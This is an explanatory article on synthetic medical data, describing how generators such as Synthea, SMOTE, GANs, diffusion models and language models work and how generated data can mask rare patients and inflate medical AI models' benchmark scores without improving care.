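# Synthetic medical data that make AI models look better than they are

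## What synthetic medical data are and how they are tested

Synthetic medical data are patient records, scans, notes or conversations that a program produces to stand in for data from real patients. Developers use them to train, and sometimes to test, diagnostic and predictive models. Susser, Schiff and colleagues (2024) point out in *Synthetic Health Data* that there is no consensus definition, and some usages include real datasets in which only the names have changed. The fabricated data are the ones that matter for judging AI models.

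A program called a generator produces the synthetic data. A model trained or tested on those data is called a downstream model. Real patients can have several diseases at once, missing blood tests, or symptoms that fit two diagnoses. A generator may lose or alter such features, an effect known as masking. If a downstream model's measured performance then rises but its performance on real patients does not, the rise is only apparent progress.

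### Four families of generator

Some generators consist of rules that people wrote by hand. The best-known medical example is Synthea, an open-source program. According to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview*, the program creates a person from US census demographics and runs that person from birth to death or the present day through a set of disease modules. Each module is a chart of states. In some states the patient waits, in others the program adds an entry to the health record, and weighted chance decides many of the moves between states. The appendicitis module, for instance, ends once the patient has had an appendectomy. Module writers take frequencies from published statistics and treatments from care guidelines, so no real person's record enters the program. However, nothing happens to a Synthea patient unless somebody wrote it into a module,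 and NIH warns that rarer and more complex conditions may be absent. *The validity of synthetic clinical data* (2019) measured how far the simulated care departs from publicly reported figures.

A much simpler method places new patients between existing ones. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, proposed it for datasets in which the sick are few. On the mammography data they used, a program that called every case healthy would have been right 97.68% of the time. SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) picks a patient *a* from the rare group, picks *b* from among the five most similar patients in that group, and creates

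new patient = *a* + λ(*b* − *a*), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

If one woman with breast cancer is 50 and has a 10 mm lesion, and another is 60 and has a 20 mm lesion, SMOTE with λ = 0.3 creates a synthetic patient aged 53 with a 13 mm lesion. She is plausible, but her age and lesion size can never fall outside the range between the two real patients. SMOTE is very widely used despite this limit. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 289 papers that apply SMOTE and similar resampling methods to practical problems. Medicine was the largest field, with 106 papers.

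Other generators learn from real data. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces records, a second learns to tell them from real ones, and the first learns to produce records that the second classifies as real. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step, so that it can turn pure noise into a new image. According to Stanford Medicine's *AI steps into the looking glass with synthetic data*, a Stanford team trained RoentGen on more than 200,000 chest X-rays and their accompanying records to produce an X-ray from a typed description such as "moderate bilateral pleural effusion and mild pulmonary edema" (fluid around both lungs and some within them). The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes similar models for CT, MRI and retinal images.

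Language models are the newest family of generators. They write clinical notes and patients' messages, and they can also play a patient who answers questions from a trainee or a medical AI system. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) gives examples of both. In one, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 3,000 messages as if from women recovering from a caesarean section. In another, the same model played a patient who knew only part of the case, sometimes half of the symptoms, while a second model asked questions and tried to reach a diagnosis.

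The families can also be combined. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) starts with records from a patient simulator and uses language models to write the notes. A complication that the simulator left out is therefore unlikely to appear in the notes.

### Why people use synthetic data

Real medical data are hard to get because privacy law restricts sharing and hospitals have little incentive to hand over data they paid to collect. Synthetic records may offer a way around this, since no single record belongs to a real patient, though Susser and colleagues caution that a generator that copies its source data too closely can still reveal who was in them. Labels are also hard to get, because a specialist normally has to read each scan or message and mark what it shows. A developer can instead choose a severity and ask a language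 model to write a message that matches it. This saves the specialist's time, but the message may not match the chosen severity.

A hospital may see only a handful of cases of a rare disease each year, too few to train a model on, but a generator can produce thousands. Castagno, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, reviewed 37 studies that generated clinical tables with trained or statistical models. They found that the main use was enlarging a real dataset, which often improved downstream models' performance on rare outcomes.

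Synthetic patients are also a cheap and safe way to test AI models. *Synthetic Data in Healthcare* (McDuff, Curran and Kadambi, 2023) describes a sepsis alarm that developers tune on synthetic patients before using it on real ones. Testers can change one patient characteristic at a time and repeat the trial as often as they need, which they could not do on a hospital ward.

Synthetic data are most attractive where real data are scarcest, but that scarcity also makes the synthetic data hard to check. Susser and colleagues note that there may be too few real measurements of rare or poorly understood conditions to build a standard of comparison.

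### Training on synthetic data and testing on them

It matters whether synthetic data are used to train a model or to test it, because synthetic test data can raise the model's score without improving the model. Suppose that of 1,000 real patients, 900 are typical and 100 belong to the tail, meaning rare or atypical cases. A model diagnoses 90% of the typical patients and 60% of those in the tail correctly, or 87% overall. If the same model is then tested on synthetic patients from a generator that produces only typical cases, it scores 90%, three points higher.

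The harm from flawed synthetic data is harder to see when the data are used for training than when they are used for testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is tested on 1,000 real patients and correctly diagnoses 90% of the 900 typical patients and 60% of the 100 atypical ones, for an overall accuracy of 87%. After retraining with many synthetic typical cases added, it correctly diagnoses 94% of the typical patients but only 40% of the atypical ones. Overall accuracy rises to 88.6% because 36 more typical patients receive a correct diagnosis, but that figure hides the 20 more atypical patients who receive a wrong one. Testing on real patients therefore protects against flawed test data but only partly against flawed training data, unless the tester also reports separate results for the kinds of patients that synthetic data are most likely to leave out.

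Training can also go wrong when the synthetic cases all belong to one group. McDuff and colleagues warn that if the generated examples of a rare disease carry some artefact of their production, the downstream model may learn to recognise synthetic samples instead of the disease. This would not help it identify the disease in real patients, whose data lack the artefact.

### Fidelity, utility and privacy

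Fidelity is how closely synthetic data resemble the real data they imitate. In *A primer on synthetic health data*, Bartell, Valentin and colleagues (2024) regard statistical comparison as the minimum check of fidelity. The comparison starts with single variables and then covers the relations between them. Utility is how well the data serve a task, and researchers usually measure it by the performance of a downstream model. Privacy concerns how much the data reveal about the real people behind them.

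Synthetic data with higher fidelity generally protect privacy less, and the usual remedies directly affect masking. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can influence the output, tends to discard outliers, as Bartell and colleagues acknowledge. In medicine, an outlier may be a patient whose disease took an unusual course.

High utility does not guarantee high fidelity either, because a dataset can support one prediction well and resemble the real data poorly in every other respect. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (2026) therefore treats utility measures as guardrails that do not by themselves define realism. Fidelity can also vary across a population. Susser and colleagues cite work on HealthGAN, a commonly used generator, whose output resembled the real data more closely for some sociodemographic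 groups than for others.

### Measures of performance

Four measures come up repeatedly in this field.

- **AUROC** is the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.
- **F1** combines, on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of flagged patients who are really sick with the share of sick patients whom the model flags.
- **Dice overlap** is twice the area that a model's outline of, say, a tumour shares with an expert's outline, divided by the sum of the two areas.
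- **Calibration** is the agreement between predicted and observed risk: of the patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk, about one in five should fall ill.

Dice and F1 are the same formula applied to different things. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, lists them as one measure.

Each of the four measures can look good while the model is flawed in another way. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk, so a model that doubled everybody's predicted risk would keep its AUROC and still send many people for treatment they did not need. SMOTE makes this kind of error more likely because it trains a model on a population with far more sick people than the clinic will see. Intharah and colleagues found 14 studies that compared calibration with and without such oversampling. Calibration was worse after oversampling in nine, no worse in four and mixed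 in one. F1 does not count healthy patients whom the model correctly classifies as healthy. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) calls this an important flaw in a tool for clinical decisions, and recommends reporting AUROC together with a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness.

### Five ways to combine real and synthetic data

In the results, R stands for real data and S for synthetic data, and the arrow points from the training data to the test data, so S→R means that a model was trained on synthetic data and tested on real data. For example, *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* (Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch, 2017) describes an adversarial network trained to generate synthetic intensive care stays. Its training data were four bedside measurements, including heart rate and blood oxygen,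 from the first four hours of real stays. The downstream model had to predict whether a patient's oxygen saturation would drop below 95% in the following hour.

| Regime | What happens in the oxygen example | What the score can tell |
|---|---|---|
| R→R | Train on real stays, test on other real stays | The baseline: AUROC 0.96 |
| S→R | Train on generated stays, test on real ones | How much a model loses by never seeing real patients: AUROC 0.88 |
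| R→S | Train on real stays, test on generated ones | Whether generated stays look like what their labels claim |
| S→S | Train on generated stays, test on other generated stays | Whether the model works on patients from the same generator |
| R+S→R | Train on real and generated stays together, test on real ones | Whether generated stays add anything, when set against R→R |

Hyland and colleagues reported only R→R and S→R results for intensive-care data. On images of handwritten digits, they also ran R→S, where accuracy was 0.988, compared with 0.991 for R→R and 0.975 for S→R. They consider S→R the more interesting test because it can reveal a lack of variety in synthetic data that R→S can miss. For example, if a generator produces only one textbook version of low oxygen, a model trained on real patients will recognise that version easily, so the R→S score stays high. A model trained on the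 generator's output will have had no other version to learn from, so its S→R score will be lower.

S→S is the weakest of the five as evidence about patients, because whatever the generator left out is missing from both the training and test data. It is also common. Apartsin and Aperstein say that almost all of their thirteen case studies are S→S. In the study of messages after caesarean section, GPT-4o-mini wrote the messages and then, with no further training, sorted the test messages by severity with an F1 of 0.98 averaged over the classes. Apartsin and Aperstein say the central open question is whether such results transfer to authentic communication.

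Testing a model on real patients does not guarantee a realistic test, however. Hyland and colleagues discarded every patient with missing measurements, which left 17,693 from a database of around 200,000. Their S→R result is a fair test of the generator, but the real patients in it had unusually complete records.

### From benchmark score to clinical value

A benchmark score is a result on a fixed test set, which often comes from the same source as the training data. External validation means testing the model on real patients from a source not used to build it, such as another hospital. Clinical value is separate from both, and means that doctors who use the model make better decisions or their patients do better. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, where they observe that a model may learn its training distribution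 and still fail at clinical tasks.

Even when every record is real, a model can perform much worse on patients from outside the hospitals where it was developed. In studies of kidney injury in intensive care, AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on outside patients, according to the review *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025). *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2025) describes a 2019 sepsis-prediction challenge in which AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but the models scored worse there than making no predictions at all on a measure that rewarded timely warnings. External validation can therefore mislead too if the tester picks a forgiving measure. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) calls for calibration checks and randomised or similar studies of patient outcomes before such systems are used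 routinely.

Hardly any studies of synthetic data go beyond internal validation. Of the 37 studies that Castagno and colleagues reviewed, 34 relied on internal validation alone and none was a randomised trial. Their review excluded studies that used only SMOTE, a resampling method, but resampling studies are tested no more thoroughly. Intharah and colleagues read 110 applications of resampling in full and found six that validated the model on data from another source and none with a prospective evaluation. The lack of trials does not show that these methods fail, and some results on real data are encouraging. The RoentGen team saw its largest improvement in classification when it trained on real and synthetic X-rays together. But a higher score can accompany better care, no change in care, or harm to a minority of patients.

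## The theoretical argument that generated data can create apparent progress

*Ethical Medical Image Synthesis* (Jin, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four computer scientists at Simon Fraser University in Canada, gives a theoretical explanation of how generated data could raise a model's score without improving care. The paper is about scans and photographs, and its case rests on reasoning, not experiments. Most of the reasoning also applies to generated records and notes, because it depends on where a generator gets its information.

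### Four levels and two kinds of authenticity

Jin and colleagues use the metaphor of a building in which real illness is the ground and each floor is a model that rests on what lies below it. They use "model" for anything that holds information extracted from a phenomenon, including a collection of X-rays or medical knowledge.

| Level | What it contains | In a chest X-ray project |
|---|---|---|
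| Real medical phenomena | Patients and their illnesses | Everyone who might have pneumonia |
| Dataset and medical knowledge | Real images, plus the human knowledge that goes into a generator's design | X-rays from one hospital, and the developers' choices about what the generator should learn |
| Image generator | A learned approximation of the dataset and knowledge | A diffusion model that produces X-rays |
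| Downstream model | What a diagnostic program has learned from its training images | A program that flags pneumonia |

They then distinguish two ways an inference can be sound. Symbolic authenticity is valid inference within a model, by logic or mathematics. Grounding authenticity is an empirical link between a particular item in a model and a level below it. Suppose a generator trained on X-rays that show either a little or a lot of fluid around the lung produces one that shows a moderate amount. The new image has symbolic authenticity because it is a reasonable inference from the training images. If it also closely resembles real X-rays, it is grounded in the dataset. To ground it in real illness, somebody would have to find a patient whose X-ray looks like that.

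Nobody could routinely match generated images to real ones, because finding matches for 100 generated images would mean collecting far more than 100 real ones, and the generator would then have saved no work. Diagnostic labels for generated images have a related weakness. The label on a real tumour can draw on the scan, the patient's history and a biopsy, but nobody can biopsy a generated tumour, so its label can rest at best on experts' agreement about the image.

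### The axiom and the theorem

The whole argument depends on Axiom 1, the premise that a model, or any combination of models, only approximates the complex phenomenon it models. Jin and colleagues support the axiom with the statistician George Box's remark that "all models are wrong, but some are useful".

Theorem 1 is that realism, meaning close agreement with the training images and medical knowledge, does not ground a generated image in a real medical phenomenon.

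1. The generator only approximates the dataset and medical knowledge, so some of its images will match nothing in them.
2. Other images will match, and these are sound inferences from the dataset and knowledge.
3. The dataset and knowledge are themselves only an approximation of real illness, so an image that agrees with them may still correspond to no patient.
4. Only evidence from a patient with the same appearance could close that gap, and a realism score is not evidence of that kind.

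The conclusion holds, but calling it a theorem overstates it, because it follows almost directly from how Jin and colleagues define grounding. They define it as something that only empirical evidence about particular cases can supply, and a realism score instead compares pictures with other pictures.

One objection to Step 1 is that an incomplete model need not produce anything false. A generator that has memorised 500 training X-rays and reprints them leaves out most of medicine, yet every image it produces belongs to a real patient. The theorem still holds, because copying, not realism, connects even these images to patients.

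The memorising generator also shows that Theorem 1 does not establish apparent progress. The theorem is about generated images that may have no patient behind them, whereas masking occurs when the generated data lack some patients' kind of illness. A generator that only reproduces 500 X-rays creates no images without a patient behind them, but it still masks nearly everything. The argument for apparent progress must therefore rest on Axiom 1 and a further step.

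### From incomplete images to apparent progress

Developers usually judge generated images by how real they look and by whether a downstream model scores better after training on them. Jin and colleagues object that neither check necessarily shows how well the model will work in clinical use. An S→S test compares the downstream model only with the generator's output. An S→R test that uses held-out images from the original collection compares it with real data, but only from that dataset. Any harm would fall on the patients the model later serves, and neither test measures its performance on them.

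They argue that harm is likely, citing research on model collapse, in which models that learn from generated data lose the tails of a distribution. They infer that a downstream model may work poorly for patients whose form of the disease the generator has smoothed out. These patients often cannot tell that the system is treating them wrongly, so the harm may go unrecorded.

The argument is that developers who use generated data may adapt the task to their model when they should be adapting the model to the variety of real illness. Generated data could hide parts of a phenomenon until the downstream model can handle what remains, which would create "an illusion of progress in performance within spaces defined by models".

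Simple algebra gives the conditions under which a generated test set has this effect. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on typical patients and *b* its accuracy on patients in the tail. Let *t* be the tail's share of real patients and *s* its share of the generated test set. If generated cases of each kind are as hard as real ones, then moving the same model from the real test set to the generated one changes its score by

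(*t* − *s*)(*a* − *b*).

For the earlier example of a generator that produces only typical cases, the formula gives the same three-point rise. The score does not change if the model handles both kinds of patient equally well, and it falls if the generator drops the patients the model handles better. Axiom 1 implies that generated data will always differ from real illness in some way, but not that the difference will favour the model.

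### Surreptitious substitution

Jin and colleagues call the underlying mistake surreptitious substitution, which means replacing something concrete with an abstract model and forgetting the replacement. They take the term from *The Blind Spot*, a book by the physicists Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson. In an interview for Nautilus' *What Science Forgets* (2024), Thompson gives the example of temperature. People began with the sensations of hot and cold and abstracted from them until they arrived at thermodynamics. Thompson thinks science needs such abstractions and objects only when people forget that they made them.

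The argument goes back to the philosopher Edmund Husserl's criticism of Galileo. According to *Phenomenology and Scientific Realism*, Husserl thought that seventeenth-century mathematical science had changed what people considered real. In medical AI, the corresponding mistake is to treat a better score on generated cases as better performance on patients.

Frank, Gleiser and Thompson also argue that people remake their surroundings to suit the limits of their machines. Jin and colleagues apply this to generated data, but the parallel is inexact. Painting guide lines on a warehouse floor helps simple robots do more work because they operate on that floor. Simplifying a dataset, however, doesn't change the patients a model will be used on, so the mismatch between the data and the patients remains. A test on a sufficiently varied group of real patients can detect it.

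### Real datasets are incomplete too

Axiom 1 applies to real datasets as well as generated ones, which Jin and colleagues accept because they count a dataset as a model. In their intensive-care study, for example, Hyland and colleagues excluded every patient with missing measurements before running any generator. If incompleteness alone were enough to discredit data, nearly all of medical AI would be discredited too.

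Real data do keep one advantage. Each real scan has a patient behind it, so a real dataset may omit an illness but is much less likely to contain one that does not exist. Generated data also pass through a second round of approximation. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, work out what follows from this. They write *P* for the population that supplied the developer's data and *Q* for the population that the model will serve. Adding generated data to the training set achieves its purpose if

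*L*<sub>Q</sub>(θ<sub>aug</sub>) < *L*<sub>Q</sub>(θ<sub>base</sub>),

where *L*<sub>Q</sub> is the error on population *Q*, θ<sub>aug</sub> is the model trained with the generated data and θ<sub>base</sub> is the model trained without them.

A generator trained only on the developer's own data cannot add information about *Q* that those data lack. It may still help by smoothing the boundary that the downstream model draws between sick and healthy patients. The studies that Kulynych and colleagues cite found at most modest gains over simple methods such as SMOTE.

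Generated data is more likely to help if the generator draws on outside information. Kulynych and colleagues describe work by Ktena and others, who used outside image collections, including unlabelled images from the setting where the model would be used. Training on a mixture of real and generated images made results more consistent across demographic groups and better at new clinical sites. The generated data helped fill gaps in the real training data rather than mask them.

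We therefore need to know which kinds of patients a dataset lacks, and whether a generator adds patients of those kinds or removes more. We cannot tell from Axiom 1, because it contains no quantities. It applies equally to a generator that loses one patient in a million and to one that loses everybody over 80.

Kulynych and colleagues add that the difficulty of checking is not unique to synthetic data. Anyone whose data under-represent a group will also have few members of that group to test on. But testing takes fewer patients than training. A hospital may have only hundreds of suitable real patients when training a model would take thousands, but those hundreds are enough to test whether generated data helped. A developer with no real patients from *Q* cannot reliably tell.

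### Unrealistic images that work

Some deliberately unrealistic images make very good training material. *Deep infant brain segmentation from multi-contrast MRI* (2025) describes a method called domain randomisation. A program starts with a label map, which marks the location of each brain structure. It usually gives each structure a random brightness, then adds noise, distortion and the effects of an uneven magnetic field, often far more strongly than in real scans. This is meant to make the model trained on these images rely on anatomy, because brightness is no longer a reliable cue.

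*ReSeg* (2026) reports that SynthSeg, a network trained only on images of this kind, can outline the structures in many types of real brain scan without retraining. Such methods perform less well when applied directly to abdominal organs, and even in the brain they are not always the most accurate. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) compared them with other methods and found that they generally ranked high. They also avoided gross errors that simpler methods can make on varied clinical scans, such as those of people with glioblastoma, a brain tumour.

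Flawed synthetic images can also be useful. *You Don't Have to Be Perfect to Be Amazing* (2023) drew on experiments with more than 100,000 chest X-rays, in which generated images were sometimes useful despite low fidelity or mode collapse, a fault in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image.

These results are compatible with Theorem 1, because the theorem concerns what an image is evidence of, and a network can learn something useful from an image that is evidence of nothing. Jin and colleagues allow that ungrounded images can be useful, and compare them with scientific theories, which can also suggest things that nobody has yet observed. A generated image might lead to a hypothesis about an unknown form of a disease, which doctors would then have to look for in patients. Generated images can also help explain a diagnostic program's decision, for instance by showing what change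 to a scan would have changed the decision.

Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, argues that the quality of synthetic data depends on what the data do rather than what they represent. Developers can work backwards from the result they want. If a vision model fails to recognise people in hats, they can paint hats onto the training images. This is a legitimate way to repair a model, but working backwards can also mask a failure. A developer who removed everyone in a hat from the test images would raise the model's score without making it any better at recognising them.

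Domain randomisation, like the painted hats, adds variety, but only of particular kinds. Random brightness prepares a network for unfamiliar scanners but does not by itself add a disease that is missing from the label maps. Offenhuber accepts that this approach shifts the burden of proof from the data to the trained model, whose behaviour on outliers is hard to test.

### Possibility, proof and intent

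Jin and colleagues establish only that masking can happen. They write cautiously that image synthesis "can be potentially used to mask" a medical phenomenon and that developers "may" adapt the task to the model. The closest they come to an example is DermSynth3D, a skin-image generator from their own group. Its developers left out acne and other diffuse conditions because they used only conditions they could confidently outline by hand. Acne may well be harder for a downstream model too, but Jin and colleagues do not test whether leaving it out raised a score. Demonstrating apparent progress would require measuring the quantities in the formula above, including the model's accuracy on real patients of the kind missing from the generated data.

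Generated data can create apparent progress without anyone intending it, although the phrase "used to mask" suggests a purpose. Jin and colleagues trace the misuse of synthetic images mostly to "fault or negligence", and they stress that well-meaning people can cause harm by following ordinary routines. Suppose a team tries ten generators and keeps the one that gives its downstream model the highest score. If the test cases are generated too, this procedure can favour a generator that omits difficult patients, though nobody chose to omit them. The score is then as misleading as it would be if the team had omitted them deliberately, although intent matters for blame.

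Automated scores of image quality carry a similar risk. *CRAFT* (2026), which describes a generator tuned to satisfy clinical criteria, lists relying on automated scores without expert review as one possible misuse.

### How masking differs from similar faults

**Fabricated research data** are invented data that somebody passes off as observations. The fault is misrepresenting where the data came from. An honest label fixes this but doesn't prevent masking, because a dataset whose files are all labeled "synthetic" can still leave out every difficult patient.

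Jin and colleagues call it misinformation to present synthetic images in a way that may lead people to think they are real. They also apply the term to models, and say a developer should not let users assume that a model learned only from real images if some were generated. They compare this to fake news, which exploits readers' trust that news is factual, and contrast it with a novel, which deceives nobody because it is openly fiction. *Generative Enhancement for 3D Medical Images* (2024) distinguishes less firmly between synthetic images and deception. It presents a generator of CT and MRI scans and acknowledges that the method, though not directly related to fraud, could count as a kind of deepfake.

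Synthetic data that lose their labels are a hard case. For example, a laboratory might publish scans labelled as synthetic, a hospital might merge them into a larger collection without the labels, and a company might then report its model's accuracy "on 10,000 patients". Nobody intended to deceive, so this is not fabrication in the usual sense, but the claim about patients is false. It counts as misinformation under Jin and colleagues' definition, which does not require intent. The score may also suffer from masking, depending on which cases the laboratory's generator left out.

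**Benchmark contamination** occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or close copies of them. A contaminated model does well because it was trained on the answers, whereas masking lets a model do well because the questions are easy. Testing on fresh cases from the same generator can reveal contamination if they are not close copies of the old ones, but it will not reveal masking, because the generator will leave out the same kinds of patient again.

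In the study of messages after caesarean section, GPT-4o-mini wrote the messages and then sorted them by severity. The study is hard to classify. The model had no further training on the messages, so this was not contamination in the strict sense, but the same model shaped both how "severe" messages were worded and which messages counted as severe. The high score may partly reflect this overlap. Testing on more messages from GPT-4o-mini could not show whether it does. Messages from a different language model would be a better test, and messages from real patients would be better still.

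Ordinary distribution shift is a difference between the patients a model learned from and the patients it is used on. Kulynych and colleagues describe a hospital that adds generated examples to its training data and gets better results in internal tests. If it then uses the model in a different clinical setting, the improvement may disappear or reverse. Masking is also a shift, but between real illness and its generated imitation. A score inflated by masking is wrong even for the original hospital, whereas under ordinary shift a sound test on real patients there is still accurate for that hospital. Comparing generated records with the real records they imitate may therefore reveal masking, but it doesn't show how patients differ at another hospital.

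This comparison fails when the source data already exclude the patients in question. A generator trained only on intensive-care stays with complete measurements could imitate them perfectly and still never produce an incomplete record. Its output would mask a feature of real care, but that feature was lost when the researchers selected their patients. Comparing the output with the source data would not reveal this gap, and a more faithful generator would reproduce it. Detecting it would require testing the downstream model on the kind of patients the researchers excluded.

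## How choices in generation make records easier for a model

Generated test cases inflate a model's score if they include too few of the patients it handles badly, or if they make sick and healthy people easier to tell apart than they really are. Routine decisions about rules, labels, filters and missing values can cause either problem, though they sometimes make the data harder instead.

### A worked example of a lost tail

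The numbers in this example are illustrative. A model gives every patient a risk score for heart attack. Healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation (SD) 1. Of the patients having a heart attack, 90% have chest pain and a mean score of 2. The other 10% have only nausea and tiredness, which do not raise the score, so their mean is 0, the same as for healthy patients. Both groups also have an SD of 1.

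AUROC is the chance that the difference between a sick and a healthy patient's scores is positive, and this difference is also normally distributed. Its mean is *d*, the gap between the group means, and its SD is σ√2, where σ is the SD within each group. Therefore

AUROC = Φ(*d*/(σ√2)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For typical patients this gives Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, and for atypical patients Φ(0) = 0.50, which is guessing. The AUROC for all real patients is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.88. If a generator produces only heart attacks with chest pain, the same model scores 0.92.

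If the hospital acts on any score above 1, the model's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) appears to be 84% on the generated patients. Of 1,000 real patients with heart attacks, however, it flags 757 of the 900 typical ones and 16 of the 100 atypical ones, so its real sensitivity is 77% overall and 16% in atypical patients.

The generated test also misleads developers who try to improve the model. Suppose Model B recognises atypical heart attacks as well as typical ones, with a mean score of 2 for both. Model C recognises atypical cases fairly well (mean 1.5) and typical ones slightly less well than Model B does (mean 1.9).

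| Model | AUROC, generated test | AUROC, real patients | Sensitivity, generated test | Sensitivity, real patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 84% | 77% |
| B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 84% | 84% |
| C | 0.91 | 0.90 | 82% | 80% |

Model B is much better for patients than Model A, but its advantage cannot raise its score on the generated test because the test contains no atypical heart attacks. Model C is also better for patients, but a developer who relied on the generated test would reject it.

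### Rules that encode guideline care

Because Synthea bases its treatments on care guidelines, a diabetes module might order a blood-sugar test every six months and start a drug as soon as the result crosses a threshold. A model trained on these records could learn to detect diabetes from regular tests and prompt prescriptions. It may then overlook real patients who miss tests or whose doctors delay treatment. *The validity of synthetic clinical data* found inaccuracies in Synthea, and *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* attributes some of them to ignoring departures from guidelines and differences in how people use health care.

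Instructions to a language model can have the same effect. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* describes a generator built by NHS England's data science team. Clinicians whom the team asked to review the notes found no record that doctors had ruled out "red flag" symptoms, which are warning signs of serious disease, so the team added a step to include this. The clinicians also found some reasons for admission too vague, such as sepsis with no identified cause, and the team made them more specific. Both criticisms were fair, but real doctors sometimes forget to document a red flag, and some real patients arrive with sepsis of unknown origin. A tool that summarises notes would encounter fewer such gaps in the corrected data.

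The team also considered but did not build an option for more complex hospital stays, in which the first impression differs from the final diagnosis or the patient catches an infection in hospital.

A theory can act as a rule too. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) bases all its psychiatric cases on one cognitive theory and acknowledges that every case inherits the theory's assumptions and gaps.

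### Less variety among patients

Generators tend to overproduce what is common. According to *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), model collapse removes rare findings first, while the output converges on common prototypes. When NHS England's team used GPT-4o to generate records, it gave almost every patient an allergy to penicillin. Each record was plausible by itself, so the fault was visible only across the whole set. The team fixed it by drawing allergies at random according to how common they are nationally.

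A generator that produces less varied patients can raise AUROC even if the average patient stays the same. Suppose healthy patients have a mean score of 0 and sick patients a mean of 1, with an SD of 1 in each group. AUROC is then Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. If the generator produces fewer borderline and extreme patients and so reduces the SD to 0.7, AUROC rises to 0.84, because the two groups overlap less. But if it also narrows the gap between the means to 0.5, AUROC falls to 0.69.

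### Starting from the diagnosis

In real care, doctors diagnose a patient after the patient arrives, sometimes without much certainty. Generation often starts with the diagnosis. A developer chooses the label "pneumonia" and asks for an X-ray to match it, and the generator tends to produce the features most strongly associated with that word.

Many image generators strengthen this tendency through classifier-free guidance, a technique that pushes each image towards its description. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), a paper on image generation in general, explains that guidance approximately draws images from

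*p*<sub>β</sub>(image | label) ∝ *p*(image) × *p*(label | image)<sup>β</sup>,

where the exponent β grows with the strength of the guidance. A high β produces sharper images that follow the description more closely, but it suppresses rare forms.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose X-rays with an obvious white patch and X-rays with a faint haze are equally common, and 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second come from patients with pneumonia. One in four pneumonia X-rays then shows only a faint haze, and a generator with β = 1 would produce the same share. With β = 3, the ratio of obvious to faint cases rises from 3:1 to 27:1, so only one in 28 generated pneumonia X-rays shows only a faint haze.

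Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, saw signs that generated photographs of skin disease can be easier for a model than real ones. Their generator could produce as many textbook melanomas as they wanted, whereas clinicians had identified melanoma with high confidence in only 5 of more than 15,000 real images. The researchers suggest that their downstream models performed better when the mix of diseases changed because such clear examples are good training material.

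A textbook image is not necessarily easy to diagnose, however. When Ktena and colleagues asked dermatologists to diagnose generated images of eight conditions, their first answer was right 56% of the time, compared with 54% for real images. They also judged half of the generated images too poor to support a diagnosis, so poor quality may have offset any gain in clarity.

Written messages can reveal their labels more directly. In one study that Apartsin and Aperstein describe, a language model wrote messages as if from cancer patients to match a chosen type of distress, and the developers did not let it name that type. This removes the most obvious clue, but a message written to express distress may still express it more clearly than a real patient would.

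### Discarding unconvincing cases

Developers often remove a generator's faulty cases by keeping only the cases that a classifier assigns to the intended label. If the classifier is also the model under test, it will score 100% on the remaining cases, however poor it is. In the heart attack example, this filter would keep 773 of 1,000 sick patients. Only 16 of those would be atypical, so the share of atypical patients would fall from 10% to 2%.

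Filtering with a different classifier has a weaker effect, which depends on how many mistakes the two models share. Suppose each misclassifies 200 of 1,000 generated cases. If they share 150 of those mistakes, 800 cases pass the filter and the tested model gets only 50 of them wrong, so its accuracy rises from 80% to 94%. If they share only 40, the number expected by chance, its accuracy stays at 80%.

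Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, used a filter of this kind for RoentGen-v2, the successor to RoentGen. Existing classifiers checked whether each generated chest X-ray matched the sex, race and age in its description. If it did not, the program generated up to three more X-rays from the same description. It failed to produce a match for 9.4% of descriptions, nearly always because of race. The filter did not check for disease, so there is no direct reason to expect it to make disease easier to detect. But it removed any X-ray that the classifier did not assign to the race on its label.

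Other filters reject cases for being unusual. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) describes one that discarded generated scans more atypical than 97.5% of real ones. It rejected 992 of 12,239 scans (8.1%). If the generated scans had varied as real ones do, it would have rejected only about 2.5%, so many of the rejected scans were probably faulty. But a filter based on unusualness cannot distinguish a faulty scan from an accurate picture of a rare tumour. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) reports a similar problem in general machine learning. Models tend to have low confidence on both mislabelled and hard examples, so removing low-confidence examples can discard both.

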